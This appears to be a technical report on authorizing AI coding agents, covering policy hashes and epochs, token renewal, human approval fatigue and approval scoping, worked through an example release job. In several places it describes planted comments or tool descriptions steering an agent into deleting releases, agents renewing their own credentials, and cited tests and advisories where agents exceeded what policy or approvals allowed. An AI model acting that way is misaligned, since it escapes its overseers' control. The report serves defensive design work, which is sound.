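| Role lists | Somebody adds a contractor to the security group, whose members may approve releases |
| Settings | Somebody takes `web/production` off the list of protected targets |
| Tool descriptions | The publish tool gains an option to delete old releases |
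| Version of the policy engine | A new version of the program that evaluates the rules reads the same text differently |

The last item is easy to overlook. Goujon's sample works as written only in version 1.0 or later of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, because earlier versions don't recognise two of the sample's keywords by default.

The company can combine all these items into one hash:

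1. It puts each file into a canonical form and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. It lists the files' names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It hashes the manifest, using the same construction as Coetzee's intent digest:

policy hash = SHA-256( label ‖ 0x00 ‖ JCS(manifest) )

If any file changes, the policy hash changes, and comparing the old and new manifests shows which file changed. When a request arrives, the enforcement point computes the hash of the files it is about to use and compares it with the hash in the token. It must not take the current hash from the agent, which could repeat the value in its token.

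Some facts change too often to include in a hash. The budget rule in Peng and Wu's example depends on how much the team has already spent, so a hash that covered this amount would change with every transfer. The service has to check facts like these when the action takes effect. Permissions can also depend on other permissions. In the tests in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), withdrawing a grant further up the chain or raising the resource's classification could end a token's authority without changing the token itself.

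### Four rules for a change of policy

If only the policy pinned in the token applies, a tighter policy doesn't affect jobs already running. If version 8 requires a load test that release 2.4 hasn't had, the agent could still publish the release until 10:10.

If only the current policy counts, a looser policy can give the agent powers that nobody considered when approving the job. Version 7 doesn't let the agent delete old releases. Suppose version 8 does, and a planted comment leads the agent to delete release 2.3. If release 2.4 then fails, engineers can't restore release 2.3. Ana and Ben never had to consider this risk, because the policy ruled it out when they approved J-17.

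The second danger is greatest when the token has a broad scope, such as "manage releases", and the policy determines what that includes. Fixing one exact action in the token, as SPT-Txn does, would block the deletion under either version of the policy.

The table compares four rules, assuming that J-17's token has the broad scope.

| Rule | Tighter version 8: can the agent publish untested release 2.4? | Looser version 8: can it publish release 2.4? | Looser version 8: can it delete old releases? | Work interrupted by a change |
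|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned policy only | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Current policy only | No | Yes | Yes | Actions that the new policy forbids |
| Refuse on any mismatch | No | No | No | Every running job, at every change |
| Both policies must allow | No | Yes | No | Actions that the new policy forbids |

Requiring both policies to allow the action gives the best result for J-17:

permitted actions = actions allowed by the pinned policy ∩ actions allowed by the current policy

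This rule also works when a new version is tighter in some respects and looser in others. Nobody has to classify the change, because the service checks each request against both versions.

The rule has drawbacks. The company has to keep version 7, its data and an engine that can run it until every job approved under it has ended. The two versions may also conflict. If version 7 requires a signature from an old key and version 8 requires one from its replacement, a release with a single signature can't satisfy both. And if version 7 wrongly blocks an urgent fix, correcting the mistake in version 8 doesn't help a job approved under version 7, so someone has to approve the job again.

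Zhang and Zhang avoid running the old policy by fixing a ceiling, a list of the effects that the agent may ever cause under a grant. The agent's authority at any time is

current authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The monitor can reduce this authority freely. It can restore or add authority below the ceiling only if the evidence meets conditions set in the grant, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. For J-17, the issuer could evaluate version 7 once, when Ana and Ben approve the job, and record the permitted actions. The service would then check each request against both that record and version 8. Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent can't make its effects exceed the ceiling. The proof assumes, among other things, that every protected action passes through the monitor and that the monitor never underestimates an action's effects.

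Refusing on any mismatch is simpler, but if the issuer then automatically gives the agent a new token under version 8, the agent can still delete old releases. In that case, the rule has the same effect as applying the current policy after a short delay.

### How much work a mismatch interrupts

The cost of refusing on any mismatch depends on how often the policy changes and how long jobs last. If changes come at random at an average rate *r*, and a job lasts for a time *t*, then

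chance that a change interrupts the job = 1 − e^(−rt)

| Changes a day | Ten-minute job | Eight-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 49% |
| 20 | 13% | Over 99% |

Covering more files with the hash makes it harder to change the job's limits unnoticed, but the hash also changes more often. Rules might change twice a month, while a large company might edit its role lists many times a day. Requiring an exact match on the whole manifest may suit ten-minute jobs, but it would stop almost every long one. The company could reduce the interruptions by listing only the files that affect each job in that job's manifest, though it might leave out a file that matters.

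Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, measured how policy changes affect systems of cooperating agents. They ran 240 cases for each arrangement. In 120 of these, the current policy allowed the action the task required.

| Arrangement | Cases in which agents did something the current policy forbade | Allowed actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use a cached copy of the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
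| Agents reread the policy first | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Agents reread the policy, and a gate checks its version | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The cached copy corresponds to the pinned-only rule, and it failed in both directions. But the experiment doesn't test the danger from looser policies, because its scoring counts anything the current policy allows as authorized. Deleting old releases in J-17 would therefore count as a success.

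The version gate prevented one forbidden action and blocked 37 allowed ones. The agents had just read the current policy, so the mistaken refusals probably came from how they filled in their proposals. Only 170 of the 240 proposals correctly identified the action, the policy version and the information behind them. A company might avoid many of these refusals by having software, instead of the model, attach the version.

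In a separate test, agents submitted proposals based on the old policy. The gate stopped every forbidden action, but none of the 120 allowed actions went through either. Zhang and colleagues then told the agents what was wrong and gave them one chance to write a new proposal, but none of the 240 new proposals met all the requirements. Agents that used the updated policy from the start completed all 120 allowed actions. When a policy changes during J-17, restarting the current step therefore looks more promising than asking the agent to correct its old request.

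Another way to reduce interruptions is to ignore edits that don't change what the agent may do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each agent an epoch that goes up only when the agent's limits change. Correcting a comment in the policy file changes the hash but not the epoch. When the epoch changes, the service refuses requests authorized under the old one, but the agent can ask for a new decision. The new limits must stay within a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent works for.

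This epoch also reflects changes that a policy hash would miss. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is authorized in epoch 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence about the agent or the market then lowers its trading limit, which starts epoch 42, so the service refuses the order. The policy hash would not have changed, because nobody edited the policy.

Shajari's design still interrupts some unrelated work because a single epoch covers all of an agent's limits. Lowering an agent's trading limit would also stop a request unrelated to trading. Separate epochs for different tasks or resources could prevent this, but Shajari hasn't built them. The tests used only a simulated broker.

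### When an old policy returns

A policy's hash identifies its text, but not when that text was in force. Suppose the company replaces version 7 with version 8 at 10:02 and tells its services to refuse tokens with the old hash. Version 8 blocks urgent fixes, so the company restores the text of version 7 at 10:06.

| Time | Policy text | Hash | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Version 7 | A | 7 |
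| 10:02 | Version 8 | B | 8 |
| 10:06 | Version 7 again | A | 9 |

A service that compares only hashes would now accept a token issued at 10:01, although the company had meant to end its validity. Goujon's model, called AAM/5C, prevents this by publishing the restored text under a new epoch. Each enforcement point keeps a minimum epoch and accepts a token only if

token's epoch ≥ minimum accepted epoch

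If the company has raised the minimum epoch to 9, the token from epoch 7 stays invalid, even though its hash matches again. The company must never lower the minimum, because that could make revoked tokens valid again. The hash still identifies the exact text that applied in each epoch.

Goujon also makes it easier to tighten a policy than to loosen it. Either of two designated people can immediately impose a restriction that the signed policy already provides as an option. A change that expands what agents may do needs both people's signatures in advance, and the company publishes it under a new epoch. Goujon reasons that refusing by default creates no new security risk, but it can still do harm, for example by delaying a fix while the site is down. The model tracks the effect on availability.

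In CapLease, Xu and colleagues store two epochs with each approval, one for the policy and one for the tool's definition. The software checks both before it uses the approval and rejects any mismatch. A new version doesn't give the agent another use of the same approval. The company must update or narrow the existing record, or ask the user to confirm again. For example, if the agent has already published release 2.4 under version 7, adopting version 8 doesn't let it publish again on the original approvals.

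### Recording the policy in a receipt

In SPT-Txn, signed receipts record the policy hash, the rule that determined each decision, the time, and hashes of the token and the declared action. Coetzee requires separate keys for signing receipts and tokens, so someone who steals the token key can't also forge receipts.

The receipts go into an append-only log, and at least one outside witness regularly signs a summary of its contents. If the company later rewrote an old receipt, the log would no longer match the signed summary.

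If Ana asks a week later why release 2.4 went out without a load test, the receipt can show that the deployment service was still applying version 7. But it couldn't have stopped the release, because none of SPT-Txn's eight checks compares the policy in use with the one in force at approval.

An investigator also can't repeat a decision from the receipt alone. Nobody can recover a policy's text from its hash, so the company has to keep a copy of every version. Receipts contain no request data either, so the investigator needs the original request and any other facts the decision depended on, such as who belonged to the security group at the time.

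### When a tool change should need a new approval

Tools can change during a job even if the company's rules don't. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. An outside supplier that runs a tool can update it without asking the companies that use it. Goujon describes a malicious case in which a tool server is safe when a company approves it but changes later. The proposed defence is to fix the version, monitor hashes of the tool descriptions and have a person review critical updates.

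Requiring a new approval for every changed byte would stop a lot of harmless work. Zhang and Zhang instead ask whether the changed part can influence a protected action under the existing grant. Applied to J-17, this might give the following results:

| Change during J-17 | Does the hash of the tool descriptions change? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The company removes a tool | Yes | Continue without it |
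| Somebody rewords a description | Yes | Review the new text, since the model reads it and it could contain planted instructions |
| The agent gains a tool that can send data over the internet | Yes | New approval |
| The publish tool gains an option to delete releases | Yes, if the description mentions it | New approval, or block the option |
| A test tool starts sending code to a remote service | Not if the description stays the same | New approval |

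The last change is the hardest to catch because the hash of a tool's description can stay the same while the program behind it changes. The company can hash a program that it runs itself, but for a remote tool it has to rely on the supplier or limit what data the tool receives and where it can connect.

The timing of the service's check also matters. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a policy engine hashes the agent's definition at the start of each task and compares it with the registered version. Adding a tool or revising a prompt requires a new registration. But a check at the start can't detect a tool that the agent acquires halfway through J-17, so the company would have to repeat the check before each important action.

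An agent can also need a new approval when its tools haven't changed. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from editing files to publishing them with the same model and tools. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes controls for coding agents, ties each human approval to an exact version of the work, so approval for one version of a plan doesn't cover the next. It also doesn't extend permission to use a test environment to production. If the agent added a database change to J-17's plan, the policy hash and the tool hash would still match, but Ana and Ben would have to approve the new plan.

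### A wrong policy can have the right hash

A matching hash proves that two policies are the same, but not that either is correct. Goujon acknowledges that the enforcement point can't distinguish a malicious policy from a legitimate one if it was signed with a valid key. Requiring signatures from two people makes it harder to get a malicious policy signed, but both may overlook an honest mistake. The signature then protects the policy from tampering without correcting the mistake, as with the mislabelled tools in Xu and colleagues' tests.

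The company can look for mistakes by testing the policy with requests that it ought to refuse. Goujon also suggests investigating any policy engine that never refuses a request in normal use. But a policy can restrict only what its rules cover. If version 7 doesn't mention database changes, testing whether the service follows version 7 won't reveal the omission.

Suppose the company meant to require two approvals for every release, but the author of version 7 typed "one". The agent could publish release 2.4 with only Ana's approval. Its token would contain the correct hash, the current policy would match the pinned one, and the receipt would accurately record that the release complied with version 7.

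## What renewal should require of the people who approved the job

J-17's token lasts ten minutes, and many jobs take longer. In an eight-hour version of J-17, the coding agent starts testing release 2.4 at 10:00 and publishes it just before 18:00. The agent needs 48 ten-minute tokens in a row. The issuer creates the first because Ana and Ben approved the job, and must then grant or refuse 47 renewals.

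If an agent can renew its own credential, a short lifetime doesn't limit anyone who controls the agent. A thief with a copied token loses access when it expires, but an attacker steering the agent through a planted comment only has to wait for the next token. Automatic renewal does help when software fails. Zhu and Wang note that when a controlling program must send a regular signal to renew a credential, the agent's authority ends soon after that program disappears. But misleading the agent doesn't interrupt the signal, so the credential keeps being renewed.

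*Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025) describes automatic renewal at a US physics laboratory. Scientists log in through a web browser the first time. A central vault keeps the refresh token and gives each scientist a vault token that lasts seven days. The scientist's software can use the vault token to fetch access tokens. These last only three hours because the laboratory distributes them widely among computing jobs, where they are most likely to be stolen. After seven days, the scientist can get a new vault token with just their ordinary login credentials. This system protects well against stolen access tokens, but each step checks only who is asking, and nobody has to decide whether a job should continue.

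### Three meanings of "the original approvals"

A rule that renewal requires the original approvals could mean any of these:

- Standing check: software confirms that both approvals are still in force, without asking anyone.
- Repeat decision: Ana and Ben each decide again at every renewal.
- Decision on change: software renews the token while nothing important has changed, and otherwise asks Ana and Ben.

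Before it issues another credential, Avirneni's broker checks that the approval still stands, using the status and end time in the approval's own record. The sample record lasts five hours and 55 minutes, from 21:05 to 03:00. If Ana and Ben's approvals lasted as long, the agent could get no new tokens after 15:55 unless someone approved the rest of the job.

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft that expires in January 2027, proposes a similar record called a Mission, which ties an agent's tokens to the one task a person approved. In McGuinness's *mission bound oauth profile*, the issuer checks the Mission's state before it refreshes or exchanges a token. A company can also end the Mission without waiting for any token to expire.

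A standing check takes none of the approvers' time, but it treats silence as consent. If Ben never learns that the agent is misbehaving, he won't withdraw his approval, and the issuer will keep renewing the credential all day. If renewal requires a repeat decision instead, the job stops unless Ana and Ben both approve it again.

Requiring a new decision on change works only if the software detects the changes that matter, which can include a new version of the policy or a change to the task itself. McGuinness's *open world oauth still needs mission shaping* gives the example of an agent that is preparing a customer's contract renewal and finds that it needs billing history from another organisation's systems. Somebody has to determine whether this is a small part of the approved task or a material expansion of it. In J-17, if the agent fixes a bug at 14:00, the build is no longer the one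 that Ana and Ben saw, so they should decide again. It is less obvious whether they should do so if the agent wants to read one more log.

### What it costs to ask every time

If every renewal needs a new decision from every approver, then

further decisions = approvers × (⌈job length / token lifetime⌉ − 1)

For J-17, this is 2 × (48 − 1) = 94 decisions, or about one every five minutes between the two approvers. Five-minute tokens would require 190 decisions, and one-hour tokens would require 14.

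Ana and Ben also have to answer requests before the old token expires. If each of them does so 99% of the time, and the misses are independent, the job has a 39% chance (0.99⁹⁴) of getting through all 94 requests without stopping.

### What people do when agents keep asking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

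A test with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the test replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana and Ben would. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

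Ana and Ben would each answer 47 requests, though over a day instead of a single session. If each of them independently caught 17% of dangerous requests, at least one would object to 31% of them. At 5% each, that falls to about 10%. The real figures could be lower, because each may assume that the other has checked.

People also approve actions that go beyond an agent's task in short sessions, where fatigue is a less likely cause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven, although the study took only about 11 minutes on average.

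A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions referred to them. For a third group, a model reviewed each action first. It referred all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. Yan also assigned some of the later participants directly to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, the results give little reason to expect people to decide well just because software asks them less often or has flagged the right cases.

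People who get too many approval requests may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show the user what the script contains.

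Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as evidence of a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If Ana has approved 46 renewals, the company shouldn't treat the 47th as already approved.

All this evidence concerns individual actions, and a renewal request probably gives people even less reason to look closely, because usually nothing has changed since the previous one. People do push back when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need correction more often, but the gap is some reason to ask Ana and Ben about the plan or the finished build instead of asking them to renew every ten minutes. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by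 Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end.

### Caps, end times and tiers

A company can limit automatic renewal without asking people each time. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, presents a design with five-minute tokens. The agent can renew with the same permissions or fewer, the system logs each renewal, and a cap limits how many there can be. Artis, who wrote the design, doesn't recommend a number. If the agent renews only when a token expires, then

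longest run = token lifetime × (renewals allowed + 1)

A cap of 47 gives J-17 its eight hours. But an agent that renews after five minutes, to protect itself against an issuer outage, would use up the 47 renewals and run out of authority after 245 minutes. A fixed end time avoids this:

new token's expiry = the earliest of (now + token lifetime, end of the approvals, end of the job)

A token issued at 17:56 would then last four minutes. The issuer has to record the cap or end time with the job. Otherwise, an agent that reaches the limit can start over by requesting a new first token.

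In Hartman's broker draft, the agent has to request a new token each time, and what that involves depends on the approval tier:

| Tier | Requests it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorized in advance and normal for the agent | Software, in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderate risk, or unusual for the agent | A person, who gets a notification; no answer within five minutes means refusal |
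| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person who also confirms their identity with a security key |

In tier 1, the agent could get 48 tokens in a row without involving anyone. That is reasonable for running tests and reading logs but not for publishing to customers. The company could therefore give J-17 two kinds of token. One covers the tests and renews under a standing check until 18:00. The issuer creates the other only once, after Ana and Ben have confirmed the exact build the agent is about to publish.

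| Renewal rule for J-17 | Further decisions | What limits somebody who controls the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent renews by itself | 0 | Nothing, until someone intervenes |
| Standing check with an end time | 0 | A withdrawn approval, or 18:00 |
| The same, with a decision before publishing | 2 | As above, and no publication unless both confirm the build |
| The same as a standing check, with a decision every two hours | 6 | As for a standing check, or a refusal or silence at 12:00, 14:00 or 16:00 |
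| Decision at every renewal | 94 | A refusal or silence, within about ten minutes |

Making two decisions about an identifiable build seems a better use of Ana and Ben's attention than making 94 that aren't tied to anything specific. The agent would still have its testing permissions all day, so this arrangement suits J-17 only if those permissions can't do much harm. If the tests use customer data, it may be worth having Ana and Ben make the two-hourly decisions as well.

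An automated reviewer could handle some of the decisions in between, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Publishing release 2.4 is such a change.

Hartman would also protect approvers by limiting how many requests an agent can send and imposing a pause after a run of approvals. If every renewal needs a decision, that pause could stop J-17. The broker would check that approvers are paying attention by occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors instead. This gives more direct evidence, because an approver who accepts one has missed it. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving. Ana owns the release and presumably wants it out, so Ben's decision is more independent.

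### An approval has to name what it covers

Renewing an approval is safe only if the record states what Ana and Ben approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws that the makers have since fixed) for three agent products: 13 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent; two for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; and two for Claude Code.

Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a version that fixed the flaw, name an approval, a list of permitted commands or an operator's policy, and describe a lasting effect outside what that approval, list or policy allowed. The rules excluded errors in reading commands, forged approvals, approvals an agent gave itself, and actions that ran with no approval. Santos-Grueiro left out four more advisories because their meaning was open to dispute. A language model independently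 applied the same rules and reached the same inclusion decision in 18 of 21 cases.

In 12 of the 17 advisories, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In one of these, a person approved a file transfer on one machine, and the approval also worked on a second. In another, the approver saw a command without some of its details. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to an approved script or a stricter policy.

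The makers classified four of those five as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, but none of the 12. If the record of an approval omits a relevant detail, checking it again at the last moment, as in commit-time authorization, can't reveal that the approval covers too little or too much. Seven of the fixes therefore made the stored approval more specific or showed the approver more. The collection doesn't show how common such flaws are, and OpenClaw's large share may partly reflect how many people examine and report on it.

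Renewal makes a vague approval more dangerous because software relies on the same record each time. If J-17's record contained only the word "publish", a standing check would pass at all 47 renewals, whatever the agent intended to publish. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (Shi and Mou, 2026) found in a controlled test that services could accept an approval without checking that it matched the whole request. The paper recommends binding approvals to the requester, resource, action, recipient and purpose.

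For J-17, the requester would be this run of the coding agent, the resource would be `web/production`, and the action would be publishing one exact build once. The recipient matters wherever data leaves the system, so the record might allow the agent to send test reports only to Ben's team. The purpose is harder for software to check, and Hartman's broker ignores the reason an agent gives. But if Ana and Ben record the purpose as job J-17, the service can compare that identifier with the one in the token.

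McGuinness would store separate hashes of the approved intent, the resulting permissions and the information people saw when they agreed. The last hash would help an investigator find out whether anything in the request was hidden from Ben, but it wouldn't help Ben understand the request at the time.

### When an approver can't answer

Requiring new decisions from the same people is a problem if one of them is asleep or has left the company. Hartman would send unanswered requests to a manager or backup, and requests outside working hours to whoever is on call. Strictly, the stand-in's decision is a new approval, not a renewal of Ben's. The stand-in also knows less about the release, so the request should include the original record and a list of what has changed.

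If Ben leaves the company at 13:00, his approval may still look valid because he never withdrew it. A standing check would have to confirm that he still belongs to the security group. The company could let the tests continue on the approval he gave while he had that authority, but require his successor to decide whether the agent may publish.

Waiting for a human decision can also stall a long job. Hartman's default is to refuse a request left unanswered for five minutes, which is safe for customers but could waste a day's testing if Ben is in a meeting. The agent can reduce this risk by asking an hour before it needs the answer. While it waits, it can continue with a token that allows tests but not publication.

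Some steps are dangerous to interrupt. If the token expires halfway through a change to the production database, stopping may do more harm than finishing. Before such a step begins, the approvers should decide whether the job may continue. If they agree, the issuer should give the agent a token that lasts long enough to complete the step.

Under Hartman's draft, tier 1 requests continue when the approval system is down, and the broker denies requests that need a person. That works for actions that never needed human approval. But J-17's tests depend on Ana and Ben's approvals even when renewal is automatic, and during an outage the issuer can't check whether either of them has withdrawn approval. It could refuse to renew the credential, or limit the agent to reading files until the system returns.

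Hartman's draft allows people to bypass the normal decision process in an emergency. Two people must authorize the bypass, the broker still logs everything, access ends after 30 minutes by default, and a review must follow. Avirneni's example for an urgent release keeps more of the usual controls. The broker issues a credential only if people have approved the code change, an incident manager has issued an override, and monitoring has recorded that the service is failing its agreed standard. Hartman's bypass can work when the normal decision system is down, but Avirneni's process depends on systems that may have failed in the same outage.

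Thirty minutes is also long enough to publish several releases, so an emergency approval should name the resource and action, just as an ordinary one does. The reviews should count how often people use the emergency route and record why. If engineers regularly use it to restart jobs that are waiting for Ben, the company needs another approver or fewer renewal requests.
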